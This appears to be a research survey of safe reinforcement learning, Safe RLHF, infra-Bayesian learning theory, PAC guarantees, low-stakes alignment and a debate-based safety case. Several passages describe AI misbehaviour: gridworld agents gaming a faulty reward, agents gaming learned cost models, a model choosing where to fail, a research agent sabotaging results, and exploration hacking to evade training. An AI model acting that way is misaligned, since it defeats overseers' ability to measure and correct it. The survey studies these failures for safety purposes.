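Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 1 but causes a collision on 10% of trips, and the slow one earns 0.6 and never causes a collision. With a limit of 0.02 collisions per trip, the best policy takes the fast route 20% of the time and earns 0.68 on average. Now suppose λ starts at 3, η is 50, and the robot takes the fast route on 60% of trips.

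1. The robot has 0.06 collisions per trip, so λ becomes 3 + 50 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 5. The fast route earns 0.4 more than the slow one, but its penalty is now 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Training therefore makes it rarer, say 10% of trips.
2. The robot now has 0.01 collisions per trip, so λ becomes 5 + 50 × (0.01 − 0.02) = 4.5. The penalty of 0.45 still outweighs the gain of 0.4, but by less, and further updates will lower it until the fast route is worthwhile again.

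The multiplier eventually fluctuates around 4, where the two routes are equally attractive, and the share of fast trips fluctuates around 20%. No fixed penalty would produce this mix, because the robot would learn to take the fast route every time if λ were below 4 and never if it were above 4. Ray and colleagues argue more generally that designers may know how much harm they can accept, but cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce that amount.

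The robot broke the limit at the start of training, and the method did nothing to prevent that. The method pushes a policy towards the limit over time, but the original problem was to prevent harm during learning.

An expected-cost limit also permits rare, severe harm. A policy that causes an accident with a cost of 1 on one trip in 50 has an expected cost of 0.02, and so does one that causes a disaster with a cost of 1,000 on one trip in 50,000. A sample of 1,000 trips has only a 2% chance of including such a disaster, and if it doesn't, λ falls as though the policy were perfectly safe. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability of a high total cost or the average cost of the worst outcomes. These better express what designers want, but the learner still has to see or predict the rare outcomes to stay within the limits.

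### Two testbeds

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for toy environments in which careless agents come to harm and clever ones can avoid it. Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of them in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In one, a robot that was not waterproof had to cross an island, and it received its distance from the water at every step. Two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Both ignored the distance because neither had a mechanism for using it as a constraint. Entering the water ended the attempt and a new one began, so the agents could learn from repeated failures.

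Another grid tested whether agents could handle a small change. They trained on a route past a lake of lava and then faced a version in which the lake's edge had moved by one cell. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, minus one per step, but the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5. Some ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. In grids with a deliberately faulty reward, the agents exploited the flaw. When the task was to water tomatoes, they learned to put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. Leike and colleagues expected this, since nothing in the agents' design discouraged it, so these results illustrate the problems more than they test a theory.

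OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) replaced the grids with simulated robots that move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at the start of every attempt, so agents can't memorize a safe path. Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on its 18 constrained environments. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore costs, and the table gives all results relative to PPO:

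| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Adding a multiplier to PPO removed 97% of the harm above the allowed limit, but also 76% of the reward. During training, the robots still caused about a quarter as much harm as they did without the multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization is more ambitious because it tries to respect the limit at every update. The researchers were surprised to find that it was much worse at staying within the limit than the simple multiplier.

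Some safety researchers doubted that constraints would help, because designers can make mistakes in a cost function just as they can in a reward function. Ray and colleagues answered that a system could learn costs from human judgements, as some systems already learned rewards. They also thought a learned rule such as "do not hit people" would carry over between tasks better than a learned reward. Four years later, another group tried learned costs on a language model.

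### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Labellers who have to pick one better answer must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different people will do so differently. Dai and colleagues asked labellers to rank answers separately on each, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Labellers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

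Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model was meant to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but they considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead, adjusting a multiplier on the cost during training.

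The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the test prompts, many of which were chosen to provoke harm, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model above the original, by margins that correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

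These improvements come from the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence about the multiplier. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better than these but worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

In theory, though, the best fixed weight should do equally well. Unlike the delivery robot, a language model trained with a KL penalty has a single best policy for each weight, and some weight gives exactly the policy the limit requires. The multiplier's main advantage is probably that it finds a good weight within one training run, which is useful when runs are expensive.

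The limit on average cost is even looser here than in the robot example, because harmless answers have negative costs and can offset harmful ones. If nine answers score −5 and the tenth scores +30, the average is −1.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. The cost model also makes mistakes. The version Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or unsafe.

Safe RLHF is the clearest case in which constrained reinforcement learning was applied to language models. *BeaverTails* (2023), a paper by an overlapping team on the safety dataset behind Safe RLHF, says that the training algorithm follows the setting of safe reinforcement learning. It calls the algorithm PPO-Lagrangian, the name Ray and colleagues had used. Safe RLHF therefore earns grade 1 (adoption), at least for research models. As with DPO, the mathematics is older than the safety research, which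 mainly contributed the argument for keeping harm separate from reward.

Evidence about Meta, a leading developer, is more mixed. Dai and colleagues cite its Llama 2 as an example of training with different models for different qualities, but with weights adjusted by hand. Llama 2 came out a few months before Safe RLHF, so its separation of the two scores looks more like grade 2 (independent discovery).

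### Successors to Safe RLHF

Later work has changed nearly every part of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier λ instead of λ itself, which keeps λ positive. It also divides the training losses by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't make the updates too big.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which can enforce a limit exactly if it applies only to the amount above the limit. If the delivery robot loses 10 points per collision beyond 0.02 per trip, more fast trips raise its score until they make up 20% of all trips, and lower it after that. The penalty weight no longer has to be exactly right as long as it is large enough.

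However, a fixed penalty on all harm can work poorly when conditions change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares a fixed penalty with adjustable caution in a simulated landscape where the risk of harming wildlife varies with the season. The agent with the fixed penalty waited too much in both summer and winter. The agent that adjusted its caution kept to its target rate of violations and explored more in winter, when the risk was lower.

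*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other variants. SafeDPO, like DPO, needs no reinforcement learning. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it addresses rare, severe harm more directly than a limit on the average. The paper's own method, LARA, does not change the model's weights and instead balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

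### Do the assumptions hold for language-model agents?

Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF for single answers and left longer conversations to future work. An agent that runs commands and sends messages faces a problem closer to the original one of safe exploration. The guarantees for safe exploration variously assume a safe starting policy, observable costs and an environment that resets, and each assumption holds only partly for such agents.

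Conservative bandits make a safe start easiest to find, because they need only a default with a known average reward. A company testing a new version of an agent can use the current version as that default. Safe Bayesian optimization needs a starting point at which every trial is safe, which is hard to guarantee for a language model because it gives some probability to almost any command. Developers could begin by giving the model read-only access, but they could not safely expand from there in small steps, because similar commands can have very different effects. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes everything on the disk.

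Safety Gym reported every unsafe contact to the agent. A software test can do the same for a deleted file, but some harms appear only later or somewhere else. A leak of private data, for example, may go unnoticed for months. A learned cost model can estimate these harms, but it is a proxy that the agent may learn to game. Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because the penalty applies only to harm that the cost model detects.

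During training, developers can let agents practise in software sandboxes and reset the sandboxes after each attempt. This is the 2016 agenda's third approach, exploring in simulation, and it makes most training mistakes harmless. It can't undo a deployed agent's mistakes, such as emailing the wrong customer. Ray and colleagues expected that training would eventually move into the real world because people are hard to simulate. If that happens with language-model agents, a limit on average cost will not protect the people affected by an early mistake. Of the three models, only safe Bayesian optimization requires each trial to be safe, and it relies on the smoothness that computer commands lack.

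## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is true

The guarantees for pessimistic agents, and most of those for agents that ask a mentor, rely on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. A delivery robot in a real city cannot meet this assumption, because a complete hypothesis about the city would have to describe every person, computer and other robot in it, and the robot's memory is only a small part of the city. The robot can't start from total ignorance either. Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that no learner can treat all environments as equally likely, or even consider them all.

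The problem gets worse when the environment contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors many times, and each assumes that the other picks moves with fixed probabilities. Both assumptions are false because both players adjust their play as they learn. Alice could also consider strategies that learn, but a strategy that does well against all of those may not be among the ones Bob considers. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) call this the grain of truth problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Solving it requires a natural and general class of strategies that includes a strategy with low regret against the whole class, and nobody has fully managed to find one. Prediction leads to a similar difficulty. If Alice had an exact model of a world that contains her, she could look up her own next move and make a different one, so the model would be wrong.

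Agnostic guarantees compare the learner only with the best policy on a list. They do not assume realizability, but they allow high regret in bandit problems. Regret can grow as √(NT), where N is the number of policies and T is the number of rounds. With a million of each, the bound is about a million, which is the most reward the learner could lose.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a different approach, infra-Bayesianism, in August 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the observation that a learner unable to learn its true environment may still learn some property of it, such as "every other bit is a 0". The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced the theory as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for situations where the truth lies outside the learner's hypotheses or where the environment can simulate what the learner will do.

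### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary hypothesis gives each action one probability distribution over outcomes. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives it a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that represents uncertainty without one fixed probability. ("Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every mixture of them.)

Suppose a bandit has a variable arm, which succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and a steady arm, which succeeds with probability 0.5. The variable arm's credal set contains one distribution for every probability in the range, and the steady arm's contains a single distribution. The variable arm's success rate may change every round, for reasons the hypothesis does not specify, so the learner has no fixed rate to estimate.

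A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities within the range. If it treats all values as equally likely, it expects the variable arm to succeed 65% of the time and picks it. The infra-Bayesian rule values each action by its worst case:

value of an arm = lowest expected reward under any distribution in its credal set

The variable arm is worth 0.4 and the steady arm 0.5, so the infra-Bayesian agent picks the steady arm. Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for whatever chooses the worst case.

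Economists and philosophers have represented beliefs by sets of probabilities since at least the 1960s, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. Kosoy and Appel built on both ideas with a theory of learning in which credal sets are hypotheses that a learner can test and discard. Their agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis does not specify. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for a worst case, but chooses it from complete models of the world, one of which must be exactly right.

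Worst-case planning has a difficulty with new information that ordinary Bayesian planning does not. Suppose a trader is planning what to do if it rains, which has a probability of one half. Customers come out either only in the rain or only when it is dry, and the trader has no probabilities for these two cases. If it rains, the trader can open the stall, which earns 1 if customers come and 0 otherwise, or make deliveries, which earn 0.6 either way. If it is dry, the trader always opens the stall.

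| Plan for rain | Customers come out in the rain | Customers come out when it is dry | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the stall | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Make deliveries | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.3 |

The best plan is to open the stall. But if it rains and the trader then ignores what would have happened on a dry day, the worst case is 0 for the stall and 0.6 for deliveries. The trader therefore abandons the plan without having learned anything unexpected.

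The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording what the dry day would have contributed, which is 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other. It adds this offset to the value of the trader's action in the rain, which preserves the comparison in the table. If there is only one distribution, the offset is the same for every plan and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Robust bandits

The simplest setting for learning with credal sets is the robust bandit, which Kosoy originally called the imprecise bandit. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives every arm a credal set. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the true hypothesis. Each round then has four steps:

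1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives that arm.
3. The environment draws an outcome from this distribution and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner gets a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

Let V* be the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis, counting each arm at its worst case. Then

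Regret(T) = T × V* − expected total reward

In the two-arm example, V* is 0.5. A learner that always picks the steady arm has no regret, even if the variable arm would have succeeded 90% of the time and the learner missed 400 successes over 1,000 rounds. Over the same 1,000 rounds, a learner that always picks the variable arm has a regret of 100 if the adversary is as harsh as the hypothesis allows, and −400 if the adversary is as generous as possible. So low regret means only that the learner gets about as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy and Pathak note that this is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight, the usual comparison in online learning.

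Because the target is easier, the learner does not need to know everything about the adversary. Suppose it is unsure whether the variable arm's range is 0.4 to 0.9 or 0.6 to 0.9. It can play the variable arm as long as that arm succeeds at least about 60% of the time. If the rate falls clearly below that, the learner can rule out the narrower range and switch to the steady arm. Otherwise, it never finds out which range is correct, but it earns at least as much as either hypothesis guarantees.

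Infra-Bayesianism still assumes a weaker form of realizability. At least one hypothesis has to be correct in what it specifies about the world, but none has to describe the world completely.

### A learner that runs in reasonable time

Robust bandits with few arms need no new algorithms, because standard methods for adversarial bandits already work. They become interesting when there are infinitely many arms and the result of one gives information about the others. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025, Journal of Machine Learning Research) proved that regret of order √T is possible for a large class of such problems, in which linear equations restrict the average outcome of each arm. No learner can improve on this rate, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T was already known to be the best possible.

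*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to problems with several steps. It includes an example in which each hypothesis contains very little. In each state, the hypothesis recommends one action and leaves the results of all other actions completely open. For the recommended action, it guarantees only that the expected reward, plus a number that depends on the next state, will reach a certain minimum.

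These theorems limit regret but not computing time, so an algorithm that satisfies them could still be too slow to use. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time learner for a special case of the 2025 problem. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds.

For example, in a linear robust bandit, a shop might set an advertising budget x each day and then see its sales in the north and in the south. The true hypothesis is that the two figures add up to 2x on average, but the split between the regions can change unpredictably from day to day. If sales in the north are more profitable, the worst case for any budget is that as many sales as possible happen in the south. The shop has to find the budget with the best worst case without knowing how total sales depend on the budget.

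The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the combinations of budget and average sales it considers possible. The ellipsoid starts out tiny. In a first version of the algorithm, the learner repeats three steps:

1. It gives each budget a value, which is the lowest profit among the average sales that the ellipsoid contains for that budget. It picks the budget with the highest value. If the ellipsoid contains nothing at all for some budget, it tries that budget first.
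2. It keeps the budget for a block of n days and averages the sales.
3. If this average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The ellipsoid covers only part of what the adversary can do, and the worst case within that part cannot be worse than the worst case overall. The learner may therefore overrate a budget but, apart from sampling error, never underrates one. The method is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the worst about everything that hypothesis leaves open.

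If a block's average stays inside the ellipsoid, the budget has earned at least its estimated value, which is at least V* minus a sampling error of about 1/√n. Such a block has a regret of at most about n × 1/√n = √n. If the average falls outside, the block may have gone very badly and cost as much as n. But each of these blocks enlarges the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about ln n of them. Leaving out constants,

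regret ≤ n × ln n + T/√n

A million rounds make 100 blocks of n = 10,000 rounds each. Blocks from which the learner learns nothing have a regret of about 100 each, or 10,000 in total, and each block that stretches the ellipsoid can add as much as 10,000 more. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret therefore grows like T^(2/3), as it does for a news site that tests its headlines in one long trial.

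The learner may never discover the whole equation. If sales happen to split evenly between the regions every day, it cannot tell whether an even split is required. This does no harm, because the learner already earns what it expects. If the split changes, the averages leave the ellipsoid and the learner adjusts.

The improved version checks the average after every round, rather than waiting for a block to end, and moves on as soon as the evidence against its current guess is strong enough. It also replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty that grows with the distance outside, so that the value of each arm takes every possible outcome into account. A misleading arm now adds about √T to the regret, or 1,000 in a million rounds, instead of 10,000. Total regret is again of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved most of the T^(2/3) result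 themselves and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, found the improvement to √T.

The special case is narrow. The possible arms and the possible outcomes must each form a ball, which in one dimension is just an interval. Kosoy and Pathak prove that three small changes each make the problem NP-hard, so that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false:

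- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the shape made by all the ways of dividing a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of results.
- The arms form a shape with flat faces.
- The equations multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown coefficients together.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy once the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

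The simplex result is probably the most discouraging of these, since many practical problems have a fixed list of possible outcomes, such as whether a customer buys, complains or leaves. But NP-hardness concerns the worst instances. Training even a small neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, yet engineers routinely train enormous ones. It is unknown whether typical robust bandits are also easier than the worst ones. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step".

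### The first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only bandits and one-shot games with few possible outcomes. As a check, they gave it a single ordinary probability distribution and ran it on four two-armed bandits, where it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as expected.

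The next test had one arm with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a rate between 0.4 and 0.8, and the rates could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picked the second arm, which guarantees a rate of at least 0.4. It was compared with Bayesian agents that were certain of one particular pair of rates, some of which picked the first arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret, meaning its shortfall from the arm that is actually better, is at most 0.3 per round (when the rates are 0.7 and 0.4). An agent that picks the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 (when they are 0.3 and 0.8).

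This is weak evidence for the method. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. They also say the test involves no real learning, because the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm no matter how often the first one did better.

The result also depends on the ranges. In the earlier example, where one arm pays between 0.4 and 0.9 and the other exactly 0.5, the infra-Bayesian agent picks the steady arm and can lose up to 0.4 per round compared with the better arm. Always picking the variable arm would lose at most 0.1. The worst-case rule maximizes guaranteed reward, which doesn't always minimize this kind of regret. The test happened to use ranges for which it does both.

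The third test was Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory about an agent whose choice someone has predicted. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box or both. If the predictor is right with probability α, then on average

- taking only the opaque box earns 10 × α
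- taking both earns 10 × (1 − α) + 1

so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes even when the predictor is nearly perfect, because the choice cannot change what is already in them.

Policy-dependent environments like this are a large part of the motivation for infra-Bayesianism, because ordinary reinforcement learning assumes the environment reacts to an agent's actions, not its policy. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule also seems to have mattered little, since an agent that knows everything about the game only has to calculate what each policy would earn.

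The last test did involve learning. One arm succeeded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also had a chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The reported figures are for runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of this catastrophe on each pull of the risky arm. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent used no such probability and planned for the worse case. The table shows results for agents that always took the action they currently rated highest.

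| Worlds | Agent | Share of runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it, hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was close to the maximum of 40, which an agent would get by pulling the worse arm all 100 times.

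The Bayesian agent needed an extreme prior to fail this badly. In risky worlds, catastrophes lose an average of 10 per pull of the risky arm, while the arm's higher success rate gains only 0.4. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds a probability above 4% would therefore also avoid the arm, once it knew which arm succeeded more often. The experiment shows that worst-case planning protects an agent from an overconfident prior, but not that it is better than a moderately cautious prior, which Aryal and colleagues did not test in this environment.

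They also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and not to √T as in the theorems. They leave continuous states, large hypothesis sets and function approximation (including neural networks) to future work.

### What the guarantee adds

David Matolcsi, who studied the theory under Kosoy, asked in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* how much better an infra-Bayesian agent would do in a world that none of its hypotheses fully describes. In Matolcsi's examples, an agent chooses between an action with no loss and a wasteful one with a loss of 1. It then sees a 0, which adds no loss, or a 1, which adds a loss of 10. Its actions do not affect what it sees, so it should never choose the wasteful one.

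Suppose the agent chooses the wasteful action for as long as the 1s appear exactly at the square-free positions, which are the numbers not divisible by any square above 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). A classical learner whose hypotheses are all the environments with finitely many states can have this flaw and still have low regret, because none of those hypotheses makes the pattern likely to last. But if the real world produces the pattern, the agent wastes 1 every round forever.

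An infra-Bayesian agent can rule out the flaw with a simple partial hypothesis: every fourth and every ninth observation is a 0, and the others can be anything. The square-free pattern satisfies this hypothesis. If an adversary shows as many 1s as the hypothesis allows, the agent loses 6.67 per round. If the adversary shows the square-free pattern instead, the agent loses 6.08 per round plus 1 from triggering the flaw, or 7.08. The flaw therefore raises the worst-case loss by 0.41 per round, so an agent with low regret cannot have it.

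This works only because the partial hypothesis explains nearly all the 0s. If the adversary could choose every observation, it would show only 1s, and the agent would lose 10 per round. The adversary would then never gain by triggering the flaw, so the agent could keep the flaw and still have low regret. Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical theory but probably still needs a very broad set of very detailed hypotheses, and is sceptical that anyone can work out which sets would be both detailed enough and small enough for a real agent.

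In Matolcsi's best-known example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and it assumes an evil deity will make everything it cannot explain go badly. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains why the deity would allow this, so it has no plan for the situation and "might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove".

This can happen because regret is measured against the best loss the agent can guarantee. Suppose touching the stove adds 1 to the day's loss and everything else adds between 0 and 3. The best an agent can guarantee is a loss of at most 3 per day. On a day when nothing else goes wrong, it can touch the stove, lose 1 and still do 2 better than the guarantee. Its regret is negative, so a regret bound does not rule out touching the stove.

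Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because an agent with better hypotheses would not be so confused by good luck. One could add hypotheses such as "everything else loses at most c per round on average", but it is hard to choose the period to average over. If the period is fixed at 100 rounds, for example, a world where the good and bad spells keep getting longer will eventually refute every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, other hypotheses of that kind become impossible to test without unreasonable losses. To find out whether a stove burns people for the first half of their lives and then turns things to gold, an agent would have to spend half its life touching stoves.

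Kosoy replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, which any learner has to do, and that early chemists may have looked equally foolish. Kosoy also thought that a set of hypotheses can probably be both rich and practical, since deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many fields. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring. It had burned its hand many times and still lost its guarantee because of unrelated good luck.

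Kosoy then accepted that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so. Kosoy proposed a stricter requirement to exclude this behaviour but soon withdrew it. Two partial hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no policy that is best for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be certain that touching it has no benefit.

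Matolcsi seems right about the theorem, and Kosoy may well be right about the algorithms people would actually build. But a regret bound is attractive because it covers any algorithm that satisfies it, and the bound alone is not enough here.

Infra-Bayesianism also does not address irreparable mistakes. Its learning theorems for environments with lasting effects assume that the agent can always return to any state, whatever the adversary does. Even the catastrophe in Aryal and colleagues' experiment is not a trap in this sense, because the agent loses 1,000 points and continues.

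Nobody appears to have used infra-Bayesianism to train or evaluate a neural network. None of the papers on robust bandits does so, and the first implementation, in May 2026, had two arms and no network. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists dozens of posts from August 2020 to December 2025. Judging by their titles, they cover theory, proofs, explanations and criticism, but not experiments on neural networks. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore at grade 5 (no trace in practice). Practitioners have had little they could use, because its theorists started from the guarantee they wanted and had no polynomial-time learner for linear robust bandits until October 2026.

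## PAC guarantees and rare failures

PAC guarantees limit only average error, just as infra-Bayesian regret bounds limit only total regret. PAC guarantees are the part of learning theory closest to how developers test language models, because a developer measures how often a model fails on a sample of requests and expects a similar rate on new ones.

Suppose a model handles 46,050 randomly chosen requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 1%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. But at that rate, ten million decisions would produce about a thousand failures. The guarantee does not limit how bad those failures are, and they could all happen on the same day.

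A PAC guarantee also stops holding when the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose a model fails on every request of one type, which makes up 1 in 10,000 requests during testing. If that type later makes up a tenth of all requests, the failure rate rises to 10%, even though the model has not changed.

Small tests can miss rare failures. A test of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a million requests, but a billion requests will produce about a thousand such failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test request produces a given harmful behaviour. The highest probability found grows predictably with the number of requests, which makes it possible to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested. The forecasts are not guaranteed, because they rely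 on an observed pattern, and they presumably also require later requests to resemble the tested ones.

The failures may not be random either. In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI's Alignment Team points out that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced model that chooses where to fail. A thousand mistakes in ten million lines of code are bugs if they are random, but could give an attacker control of the system if they are carefully placed.

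### When a good average is enough

Whether a thousand failures matter depends on how much harm one failure can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system matters. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do serious damage.

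Christiano's formal version uses three numbers. T is the number of decisions, and ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the total value, assuming that the system behaves as intended afterwards. The latency k is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from the result of an earlier one. The goal is to do worse than an aligned system by no more than about

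ρ × k × √T

Suppose a company's model answers customer emails, a bad answer costs at most $10, and retraining takes effect after 100 emails. Over 100 million emails, the bound is $10 × 100 × 10,000 = $10 million, or 10 cents per email, ignoring constants. Over 10 billion emails, it is 1 cent each.

Online training can achieve this because online learning theory bounds the actual system's total shortfall relative to an aligned system. If the aligned system's decisions are replaced with the actual system's one at a time, each replacement reduces the value by the difference between the two decisions, and the shortfall is the sum of these reductions. The bound holds even if the inputs change. The system then does badly for a while before it adapts, which people can tolerate in a low-stakes setting.

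The bound cannot rule out catastrophe in a high-stakes setting, because it is never smaller than ρ, the cost of the worst single decision. If one email could cost a company $1 billion, that loss would be consistent with the theorem, and retraining the model afterwards would not recover the money. Such a setting needs a limit on the total chance of catastrophe, which the theory of asking a mentor tries to provide.

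Christiano acknowledges two gaps in the argument, even where stakes are low. The argument assumes a perfect objective, meaning that training can measure how good each decision really was. The √T bound has also been proved only for convex losses, not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, on the plausible but heuristic grounds that any difficulty in finding the best network should hinder aligned and unaligned networks alike.

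Christiano introduced the distinction to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing catastrophes. Low-stakes settings can still be harmful, because a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing.

### A safety case based on debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to get a better objective when an AI system's work is too difficult for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

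Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, combine this idea with online training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The argument has four main claims:

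| Claim | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught both debaters to play nearly as well as they can | Signs that training has converged | Exploration hacking |
| When both play that well, the agent is wrong in only a small fraction of cases | A proof about the rules of the debate, and reliable judges | Systematic human error, and false arguments whose flaw is too hard to find |
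| The error rate stays low after deployment | Online training | Fails if stakes are high |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Low stakes | Fails if stakes are high |

In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule out this behavior.

Online learning supports the third claim. Debates continue after deployment and cover every answer and action, and the company retrains the models at regular intervals with the same reward as before. This is Christiano's argument with an imperfect objective. If debate leaves an error rate of ε′ even after training, the bound becomes roughly

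ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

The added term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so more training time does not make it negligible.

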